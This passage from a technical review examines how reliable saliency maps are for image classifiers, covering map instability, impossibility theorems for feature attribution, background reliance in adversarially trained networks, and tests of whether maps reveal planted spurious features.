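Even one network can give very different maps for two pictures that a person can't tell apart. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness steps. The label stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterward. This happened with plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT maps.

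The figure is less alarming than it seems, because two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph would share only about 2%. Ghorbani and colleagues also noted that random changes mostly disturbed small areas of the maps and left their overall shape much the same. Someone can also change a map without changing the predicted label by deliberately altering the image or the network.

They explain the instability by the curvature of the network's function. To a first approximation, a small change $\delta$ in the image changes the gradient by

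$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear classifier $H$ is zero, and the map never changes. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient jumps where two pieces meet. Take $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1, 0.99)$ the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.99, 1)$ the output is still 1 but the gradient is $(0, 1)$.

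Both maps in this example are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their photographs. The gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, but that sensitivity changes easily. Shah and colleagues add that stability and faithfulness are separate properties. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but uninformative, and a faithful map of an unstable network has to be unstable.

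Training affects this instability even when it isn't meant to change what the network relies on. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) shows that gradient maps are more stable when training ends in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. A more stable map may therefore come from the flatness of that region.

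Stability scores also depend on how well the network is trained. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) applied a common measure to well-trained and poorly trained networks and found that the ranking of attribution methods changed. Integrated gradients came last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the poorly trained one. A comparison of two training methods could have the same problem if their networks differ by ten percentage points in accuracy.

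The difference between two networks' maps of a single photograph has to be larger than the difference between one network's maps of that photograph and of slightly noisy copies. Otherwise, it may be due to where the photograph happens to lie among the linear pieces.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a map can tell a user about how a network would respond to changes near an image. Suppose the user wants to know whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the output. The user has some rule that takes the map and gives an answer. Let the rule's sensitivity be the lowest probability of a right answer over all networks whose output rises, and its specificity the lowest over all networks whose output falls. For certain attribution methods, every possible rule satisfies

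$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss gives a half for each, so no rule can guarantee to do better than chance. The same holds for deciding whether a network responds to a feature at all, which a user needs to know to find a spurious feature.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, so its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is also linear, which here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory.
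- The family of possible networks is rich enough to include functions made of a few linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.
- The baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black image is usually far enough away.

A one-pixel example shows why the result holds. Let the image be $x = 1$ and the baseline 0. Network A computes $f(x) = x$. Network B rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls with a slope of $-2$ and passes through 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so by completeness the pixel's score is 1 for both networks. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises A's output and lowers B's. The score depends on the network's behavior along the whole path from the baseline to the image, while the user's question is only about its behavior at the image.

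Two networks can behave identically near the image and give a pixel any two different scores, because they can differ closer to the baseline. So they can use the pixel in the same way, for every change the user cares about, and still give different maps.

The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it gives the correct answer for small enough changes. In the example, it is 1 for A and $-2$ for B. But nobody knows in advance how small the change must be, and replacing a background is not a small change.

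The theorem covers the worst case over all possible networks, and saliency maps might be more reliable for trained ones, so the researchers tested networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the maps could be used to predict the effect on the output. Predictions from integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were all about as accurate as guessing, although the last two, which are local methods, sometimes did much better on tabular data with few features. Single pixels are a hard test, because one pixel rarely matters much in a photograph. The experiment doesn't show that maps would be as poor a guide to the effect of changing a whole object.

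*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scores for whole groups can succeed in such cases. Because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, this favours scoring regions over scoring individual pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the network many times on changed inputs instead of using maps. This can work where complete attribution methods fail, provided there is a limit to how fast the output can change. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change to ten pixels that might contain a watermark changes the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary together, so for whole photographs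 researchers have to choose a few changes they care about, such as putting the same object on a new background.

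## Do networks with object-shaped maps rely more on the object?

Adversarially trained networks are the natural test case because their gradient maps follow the outlines of objects. Experiments on altered photographs suggest that these networks depend less on fine texture than standard networks do. But many of them, especially those trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, also depend more on the background.

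### From texture to shape

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined saliency maps and then tested what the maps suggested. They trained 11 ResNet-18 networks on each of three data sets: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) and Caltech-256 (about 30,000 larger photographs in 257 categories). Nine of the 11 had adversarial training, with various attacks and perturbation budgets, and one had standard training. The last also had standard training but was deliberately underfitted, so that its accuracy on ordinary images was close to that of some adversarially trained networks. Without this control, the lower accuracy that adversarial training brings might explain any difference on altered images.

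The SmoothGrad maps of the adversarially trained networks had sparse bright pixels, mainly on the contours of objects. The maps of the standard and underfitted networks were noisier. Zhang and Zhu took this as a sign that adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape, and they altered the test images to check.

Their first alteration repainted each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which destroys most of the texture and keeps the outlines. The second, which they called saturation, pushes every colour value $v$ towards 0 or 1:

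$$v' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v - 1)\,|2v - 1|^{2/p}$$

At $p = 2$ the image doesn't change. A value of 0.6 becomes about 0.83 at $p = 8$ and 0.998 at $p = 1024$, so soft shading disappears while strong edges remain. The third alteration cuts the image into a grid of patches and shuffles them, which keeps texture but destroys shape. The table gives results for Caltech-256. Every row except the first counts only images that the network classified correctly before the alteration.

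| Test images | Standard | Underfitted | Adversarial (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Repainted | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Saturated, p = 1024 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 patches | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 patches | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

Saturation and filtering give the clearest results. On saturated images, the underfitted network did almost as badly as the standard one. When Zhang and Zhu removed the fine detail from the photographs, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified 71.1% of them correctly, against 15.8% for the standard network. When they kept only the fine detail, the network trained against attacks classified 3.6% correctly, against 16.5% for the standard network.

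The other results are weaker. On repainted Caltech-256 images, the adversarially trained networks led the standard one by only three to six percentage points, but by more on Tiny ImageNet. With 4 by 4 shuffling, the underfitted network also fell 18 points behind the standard one, so more than half of the 31-point gap in the table could come from lower accuracy.

These experiments measure reliance directly, and they support the view that adversarial training changes what a network uses. But Zhang and Zhu altered the whole picture each time, and texture and shape occur in both the object and its surroundings. For example, a dog's fur is texture, and a fence behind the dog has a shape. Their results therefore can't separate reliance on the object from reliance on its surroundings.

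### Newer tests of shape

Later researchers disputed even the claim about shape. The usual test, called cue conflict, uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a boat's shape with a chair's texture. A network's shape bias is $n_s / (n_s + n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of outline.

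Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They built a set of 6,000 images, each isolating either a shape or a texture that people can recognize, and scored each network by how highly it ranked the right label among all its classes. For 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, the old test showed a strong shift towards shape (p = 0.00005), while the new one showed no significant shift (p = 0.489). Adversarial training also didn't make the networks better at using either cue.

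A non-significant result for 12 networks doesn't prove there is no effect. Kim, Lee and colleagues had expected this result and used it to validate their test. Their objection to the ratio doesn't apply to Zhang and Zhu, who reported plain accuracy. Kim, Lee and colleagues also found that networks that did well on the shapes in cue-conflict images tended to do well on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes. This finding is relevant to the repainted images because it suggests that Zhang and Zhu's networks may have become better at using edges without becoming better at recognizing whole shapes.

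*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests how well networks recognize whole shapes, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognizes both pictures. With nine categories, guessing would get both right about 1.2% of the time. Adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets raised the shape bias on the cue-conflict test but left this score unchanged.

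Across their 86 networks, Doshi and colleagues also compared shape bias with reliance on the object rather than the background. The correlation was only 0.32, so shape bias accounts for about a tenth of the variation in that reliance. The anagram score correlated with it more strongly, at 0.76. A network can thus gain shape bias without depending more on the object, and researchers have to test its reliance on the background separately.

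### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, ran such a test. Their data set, RIVAL10, contains 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as dog, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the object in each photograph, which gives a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The researchers then added random noise $n$ to one region at a time:

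$$x_{\text{fg}} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad x_{\text{bg}} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + n \odot (1 - m)\big)$$

Here "fg" is the foreground (the object), "bg" is the background, and clipping keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. The researchers used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the 255-step brightness scale, and drew ten new noise samples per photograph at each level. They tested ResNets and vision transformers already trained on other, larger data sets, keeping the weights fixed and training only a new final layer for the ten classes. All the networks then classified more than 90% of unaltered test images correctly.

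Some networks tolerate noise much better than others wherever it falls, so the raw difference in accuracy would be misleading. Moayeri and colleagues therefore defined relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). With $a_{\text{fg}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$ for the accuracy under noise in each region and $\bar{a}$ for their average,

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

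Suppose a network's accuracy is 0.80 with noise on the background and 0.60 with noise on the object. The average is 0.70 and the gap is 0.20. The largest possible gap with that average is 0.60, which occurs when one accuracy is 1.00 and the other is 0.40. The RFS is the actual gap divided by the largest possible gap, 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33. A network with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85 has a smaller gap of 0.10. But the largest gap its average allows is 0.20, so its RFS is higher, at 0.50. The RFS is 1 when noise matters only on the object, 0 when it matters equally in both regions, and −1 when it matters only on the background.

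The ResNets adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ attacks had the lowest RFS of all the groups, much lower than that of standard ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues called this somewhat surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to attack. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy.

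Networks with object-shaped maps may still rely on the object, since most networks in the study were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. The effect of noise also depended heavily on the class. For ships, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object.

### What the maps of these networks showed

Moayeri and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM maps for the same networks. They scaled each map from 0 to 1, kept the pixels that scored at least 0.5 and measured how well these overlapped with the outlined object. On average, the overlap was similar for all the groups, despite the large differences in RFS. None of the five alignment measures they tried, including this one, clearly separated the groups. The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS but were among the networks with high alignment. Someone who judged the networks by these maps would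 have missed the trend in RFS, or even reversed it.

The researchers explain this only briefly, writing that saliency maps "may give an incomplete picture of model sensitivity" and that a map can align with the object without the network being sensitive to noise there. The threshold may be part of the reason. Suppose the object covers 20% of a picture and scores 1 everywhere, while the background scores 0.4 everywhere. The background then has 62% of the total score, but the threshold removes all of it, and the remaining map overlaps the object perfectly. The threshold can't be the whole reason, because one of the five measures, the object's share of the total score, didn't separate the groups clearly either.

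Also, adversarially trained networks first looked tidy in maps of input gradients, not in Grad-CAM maps. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that another saliency method might have agreed better with their noise tests. They did not compute input gradients, so we can't tell from their study how much of those networks' gradient maps fell on the object. Still, the study shows that networks trained adversarially, a method known to give object-shaped gradient maps, can be relatively more sensitive to the background.

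The maps helped the researchers find candidate spurious features. When they sorted photographs by how poorly the maps matched the object, they found maps that highlighted water around ships, and twigs and bird feeders around birds.

They also examined single units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which bears on the claim that such networks have more meaningful internal features. For each attribute, such as floppy ears, they picked the unit whose Grad-CAM maps best matched the outlined attribute on the training images that activated it most. Within a single class, such as dogs, the maps also matched the attribute on new images. But across all classes, the unit's activation did not separate images with the attribute from images without it, so a unit with convincing maps of an attribute may not reliably detect it.

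### Twenty adversarially trained networks

A follow-up, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022), compared twenty adversarially trained ResNets with two standard ones. Ten were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with five budgets for each norm and two network sizes. The comparison used five benchmarks, two of which paste objects onto new backgrounds.

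ImageNet-9 sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. One version of the test images shows each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and the other uses a background from a randomly chosen class. The difference in accuracy between the two is called the background gap. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the gap isolates the effect of a background that no longer matches the label. The gap was larger than the standard networks' gap for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks, but for only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. Accuracy on random backgrounds was lower than on same-class backgrounds by a relative 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget ($\epsilon = 5$) and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

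Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. The researchers trained a new final layer on these pictures and compared test accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger gap between the two accuracies than the standard network of the same size.

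The other three benchmarks use real photographs without pasted objects. On RIVAL10, the RFS fell as the budget grew, for both norms. A similar measure on a data set covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes fell for $\ell_2$ training but not for $\ell_\infty$ training. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet photographs with added noise or blur, which affect object and background alike, their accuracy fell only in proportion to their ImageNet accuracy. But ObjectNet also changes rotations and viewpoints, so it can't show that the background was responsible.

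### Why an attack can favour the background

The follow-up also explains how adversarial training could increase reliance on a spurious feature. The argument uses linear regression, where the model predicts a number $y$ as $\theta \cdot x$. Some inputs, the core features, determine $y$ up to noise. The others are spurious and only correlate with the core features. For an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the worst squared error on one example is

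$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big(y - \theta \cdot (x + \delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - \theta \cdot x| + \epsilon \|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The second term is the same kind of penalty that explains why $\ell_\infty$ training gives sparse gradients. Here it affects which inputs the model uses.

This example has one core feature that always equals $y$ and one spurious feature that equals $y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. All quantities are normally distributed, and $y$ has a standard deviation of 1. A model can put all its weight on the core feature, $\theta = (1, 0)$, or split it equally, $\theta = (0.5, 0.5)$. The table gives the average squared error of each model, using the formula Moayeri and colleagues derived for normally distributed inputs, with a budget of 0.5.

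| Attack | Core feature only | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature three times as large | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Without an attack, using the core feature alone works better. An $\ell_2$ attacker can shift the core-only model's prediction by 0.5, because it can put its whole perturbation on the one input the model uses. Against the split model, it has to divide the perturbation between two inputs and can shift the prediction by only 0.35. This reduction outweighs the noise in the spurious feature. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every input by 0.5 at once, so splitting the weight gives no protection. In the last row, the spurious feature is three times as large and its weight is a third as large. The attacker's limit for each input stays the same, so attacking the spurious feature has less effect, and using that feature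 helps again.

The theory therefore predicts that $\ell_2$ training increases reliance on spurious features, and that $\ell_\infty$ training does so only when those features are large compared with the core ones. The experiments broadly follow this pattern. An artificial test also supports the idea that a large spurious feature can protect against attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their label and trained standard networks on them. The more reliably the tint matched the label, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided the test images had the same tints.

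The argument also fits the digit-and-letter images of Srinivas and colleagues, where $\ell_2$ training reduced the relative sensitivity to the letter. Weight on an uninformative input, such as that letter or the patch in BlockMNIST, adds error without helping to predict $y$. The background of a photograph often does help to predict $y$, so adversarial training can have the opposite effect there.

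The theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but in a photograph a spurious colour may be on the object itself. It also assumes linear models and unlimited data. It doesn't explain why some $\ell_\infty$ networks seemed to rely on the background less than standard ones did.

### Objections to the background tests

Heavy noise is as unnatural as a masked patch, and networks may react to it differently for reasons unrelated to reliance. Noise that is equally strong at every pixel also disturbs a large region more in total than a small one, but Moayeri and colleagues found nearly the same trends when they repeated the RIVAL10 test with noise of equal total size ($\ell_2$ norm). Tests without noise give better evidence. Grey backgrounds, pasted backgrounds and mismatched birds are all artificial in different ways, and their results for $\ell_2$ networks agree in direction.

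The difference in accuracy is a more serious problem. In the follow-up, the standard ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, while the one trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget classified only 56.1% correctly. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) reports that the creators of ImageNet-9 found that more accurate networks rely less on backgrounds. Some of the larger gap after adversarial training might therefore come from lower accuracy. Dividing the gap by accuracy corrects for the level of the scores, but not for this effect. An underfitted standard network of the kind Zhang and Zhu used would help to separate the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy, but the follow-up did not include one.

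The conclusion also depends on the norm. The evidence of greater reliance on backgrounds is fairly consistent for $\ell_2$ training, but the results for $\ell_\infty$ training are split almost evenly (five out of ten on ImageNet-9 and six out of ten on Waterbirds). Yet $\ell_\infty$ training gives the sparsest gradient maps, so we can't tell from a sparse or object-shaped map whether reliance on the background has increased or decreased.

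More recent work extends these findings but does not repeat the comparison of twenty networks. Fatima and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto backgrounds from which they had digitally removed the original object. A standard ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 65.9% on the original background and 46.6% on a random one when the object box was centred and covered a quarter of the picture. When the box covered a sixteenth of the picture, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 8.7%. The effect of the background therefore depends heavily on the size of the objects in the test pictures.

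*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) examines a form of adversarial training that also uses images altered to make the network more confident. This variant increased the overlap with the background more than ordinary adversarial training did, which the paper interprets as greater use of contextual shortcuts. But suppressing all background features greatly reduced accuracy for some classes, while others lost little or even gained. The background is therefore useful context for some classes, so relying on it less isn't always an improvement.

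### When overlap with the object predicts accuracy

The studies of adversarial training compare a few kinds of network. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, asked more generally whether networks whose maps focus on the object are more accurate when the background misleads. They trained many versions of a ResNet-50 with three remedies for reliance on backgrounds, alone and in combination:

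- a penalty on the input gradient outside the object, which acts directly on the map
- extra pictures with the object removed and the hole filled in, on which the network had to avoid the original label
- extra pictures with the object intact and the background scrambled or replaced, on which the label stayed the same

They computed maps with DeepLiftShap, a variant of DeepLIFT, and scored how well each map ranked object pixels above background pixels. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 when every object pixel ranks above every background pixel.

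On ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs, networks with better-focused maps were no more accurate. This makes sense, because a typical background helps to identify the class. When every object appeared on a background from one particular wrong class, focus did predict accuracy, accounting for 40% of the variation between networks ($R^2 = 0.4$). On mismatched Waterbirds, $R^2$ was only 0.08. For photographs from wildlife cameras, it was 0.16 at locations that were new to the networks and 0.07 at familiar ones.

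The results for mismatched Waterbirds show why the relationship was so weak.

| Training | Focus on the bird | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.8 | 76.1% |
| Weak gradient penalty | 55.0 | 77.6% |
| Strong gradient penalty | 57.7 | 72.4% |
| Extra pictures without the bird | 48.4 | 85.6% |
| Extra pictures with random backgrounds | 50.6 | 80.7% |
| All three remedies | 50.2 | 90.6% |

The strong penalty gave the best-focused maps and the lowest accuracy. Training on pictures without the bird raised accuracy by more than nine points, while the maps stayed about as focused as before. Evidently, a penalty on the gradient can move the bright pixels onto the bird without making the network rely less on the water.

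Accuracy also depends on how well a network recognizes the object, so Chang and colleagues measured the background's influence more directly. They put ImageNet-9 objects on backgrounds from a particular wrong class and recorded how much the probability of that class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points for the standard network, 9.2 for the one trained with scrambled backgrounds, and 7.4 for the one trained with objects removed. The networks' focus scores on the same pictures were 58.2, 61.6 and 58.7, respectively. Training with scrambled backgrounds gave better-focused maps than training with objects removed, but left the network more influenced by the background.

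## Can saliency maps tell apart networks that are known to differ?

When researchers compare two training methods, they don't know beforehand how the resulting networks differ, so they can't check what the maps seem to show. Some researchers have therefore built a known difference into two networks and tested whether the maps show it.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures of each combination. Every picture therefore has two correct labels. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

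Removing parts of the pictures confirmed that the networks rely on different pixels. The object network's accuracy was 91.1% on the full pictures, 93.1% when grey replaced the scene, and 9.7%, about chance, without the object. The scene network's accuracy was 94.0% on the full pictures, 95.5% without the object, and 9.8% when grey replaced the scene.

An accurate map should give the object's pixels much more credit in the object network than in the scene network. The *model contrast score* measures the difference:

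$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Yang and Kim computed $G$ by scaling each map from 0 to 1, averaging the scores of the object's pixels, and averaging again over the pictures the network classified correctly. If the object's pixels average 0.6 in the first network and 0.2 in the second, the contrast is 0.4. They used a difference because a method that scored every pixel zero would otherwise look good at ignoring the object in the scene network.

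Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods, followed by SmoothGrad. The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all scored lower. TCAV, which doesn't produce a map, did best overall. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as dogs, and TCAV estimates how strongly that concept affects the network's output.

However, the score favours smooth maps. Suppose a gradient map assigns the maximum saliency of 1 to a tenth of the object's pixels in the object network and 0 to the rest, and assigns 0 to the whole object in the scene network. The map separates the two networks perfectly, but its contrast is 0.1. A Grad-CAM blob that averages 0.7 over the object in the object network and 0.3 in the scene network scores 0.4. Some of Grad-CAM's higher score may therefore come from its coarse grid.

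Yang and Kim also varied how much the object helped identify the scene. They trained ten scene networks on pictures in which every bamboo forest contained a dog. No other scene had dogs in the first network's training pictures, so a dog identified the class, but by the last network all ten scenes had them and a dog no longer helped. The table shows each network's accuracy on bamboo forests.

| Scenes with dogs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
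|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog present | 97% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Dog removed | 78% | 77% | 81% | 75% | 78% | 81% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The credit that Grad-CAM and TCAV gave the dog closely followed how much accuracy the network lost when the dog was removed. The other methods' credit changed much less, and guided backpropagation showed the dog's outline for every network. But the networks fall into two groups. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when up to six scenes had dogs, and by at most two points when seven or more did. The experiment therefore shows that Grad-CAM can separate networks that use the dog from networks that don't, but it hardly tests whether Grad-CAM can detect smaller differences.

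In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted dog-like patches until adding one to a picture left all the logits nearly unchanged. In over 80% of pictures, every method except the plain gradient and Grad-CAM still assigned much more importance to the patch than to the scenery it had covered. Maps from those methods can therefore highlight a conspicuous object that barely affects the output.

### Four planted faults

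*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested which of four faults in a network the maps from 15 attribution methods would expose: a spurious background, mislabelled training images, weights reset by accident, and test images of the wrong kind.

For the first fault, they trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of the backgrounds when they contained no animal. Most methods exposed this fault. The researchers used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal map that gives all the credit to the background, and 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08, probably because they concentrate the credit in a few pixels while the ideal map spreads it evenly. All 15 scored at least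 0.78 against a second ideal map, which the researchers weighted by each method's own map of the background alone.

The maps did not reveal the mislabelled images. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned its correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This need not be a fault in the maps, because a map shows where the evidence is, and a network can use the same pixels of a bird whether it has learned to call it "bird" or "dog".

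Resetting the weights gave much the same results as the earlier randomization tests. For the fourth fault, the researchers gave pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST to networks trained on other tasks. The plain gradient maps from a clothing network and a handwritten-digit network had an SSIM of 0.70, which suggests they looked fairly alike, but their rank correlation was 0.001. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily miss that the networks had learned different tasks.

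The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
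| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the network with wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They rejected the networks with the other two faults for the same reason. The maps for the network that relied on the background contained evidence of that fault, and most participants said that these maps did not highlight what they had expected. Some still recommended the network, and with integrated gradients its median rating was no lower than the normal network's.

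### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In that experiment, the sky is easy to suspect because it fills the picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who don't know which spurious feature to look for. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images in each of three datasets (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs). They called a network spurious if adding the feature to images of other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class, and normal if none of the three features had this effect on more than 10%.

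The table gives the average SSIM for hand X-rays with the tag. The ideal map gives all the credit to the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: spurious network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag present: spurious and normal networks | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
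| Tag absent: spurious and normal networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows the case where saliency maps can help. A user who suspects the tag can choose images that contain it, compute maps for the class associated with it, and see the tag highlighted. But the second row shows that the tag also stands out in the maps of a network that does not rely on it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of the normal network matched the ideal map slightly better than those of the spurious network, at 0.76 against 0.71. Even a user who knows about the tag could therefore misidentify which network relies on it.

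A user who has never heard of the tag may only look at images without it, as in the last row. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that this user would not learn of the problem from the maps, though their numbers are hard to interpret. The similarity of 0.37 between the two networks' gradient maps is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But maps from two normal networks with different random starting weights might differ just as much, and a difference on an untagged image doesn't show that a tag is responsible. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no method revealed it reliably even when the researchers knew it was there.

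They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told only one group about possible spurious features. Without any explanation of its predictions, the spurious network had a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both groups. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median to 3 in both groups, so even the participants who knew about the features didn't reject the network. Only those who knew about the features and used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

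A saliency map can't highlight a feature that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example with a planted red patch. The network mistook a sheep for a cow, and Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the patch's role because the patch wasn't in that picture. It appeared only when the researchers traced the prediction back to influential pixels in the training images.

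### Differences that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity measures in the 2022 study. They found that artificial maps of pure noise scored almost the same on these measures as artificial maps that perfectly showed what each network relied on. They proposed instead to train a classifier to tell from a single map whether it came from a spurious or a normal network.

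They trained 100 networks of each kind to recognise simple shapes, with a square, a stripe or random noise as the spurious feature. They then trained the classifier on the integrated gradients maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes, depending on the feature, and at least 98% of the time on pictures of three-dimensional shapes. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier succeeded even on pictures that lacked the feature and belonged to unrelated classes, in which people could find no obvious sign of it.

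The maps therefore contain more information than people extract. But the classifier needed maps from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted into spurious and normal. It may also have used a side effect of the training data on the gradient that has little to do with which parts of an image each network uses. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the two kinds of map can be told apart, which is a weaker requirement than showing how they differ.

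### Comparison with a group of normal networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supplied the baseline that the similarity scores lacked. They trained 12 reference ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet in the same way, changing only the random seed, and compared them with 24 networks that differed in some known respect. For each photograph, they computed an anomaly score:

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the new network's map to the reference maps}}{\text{average distance between two reference maps}}$$

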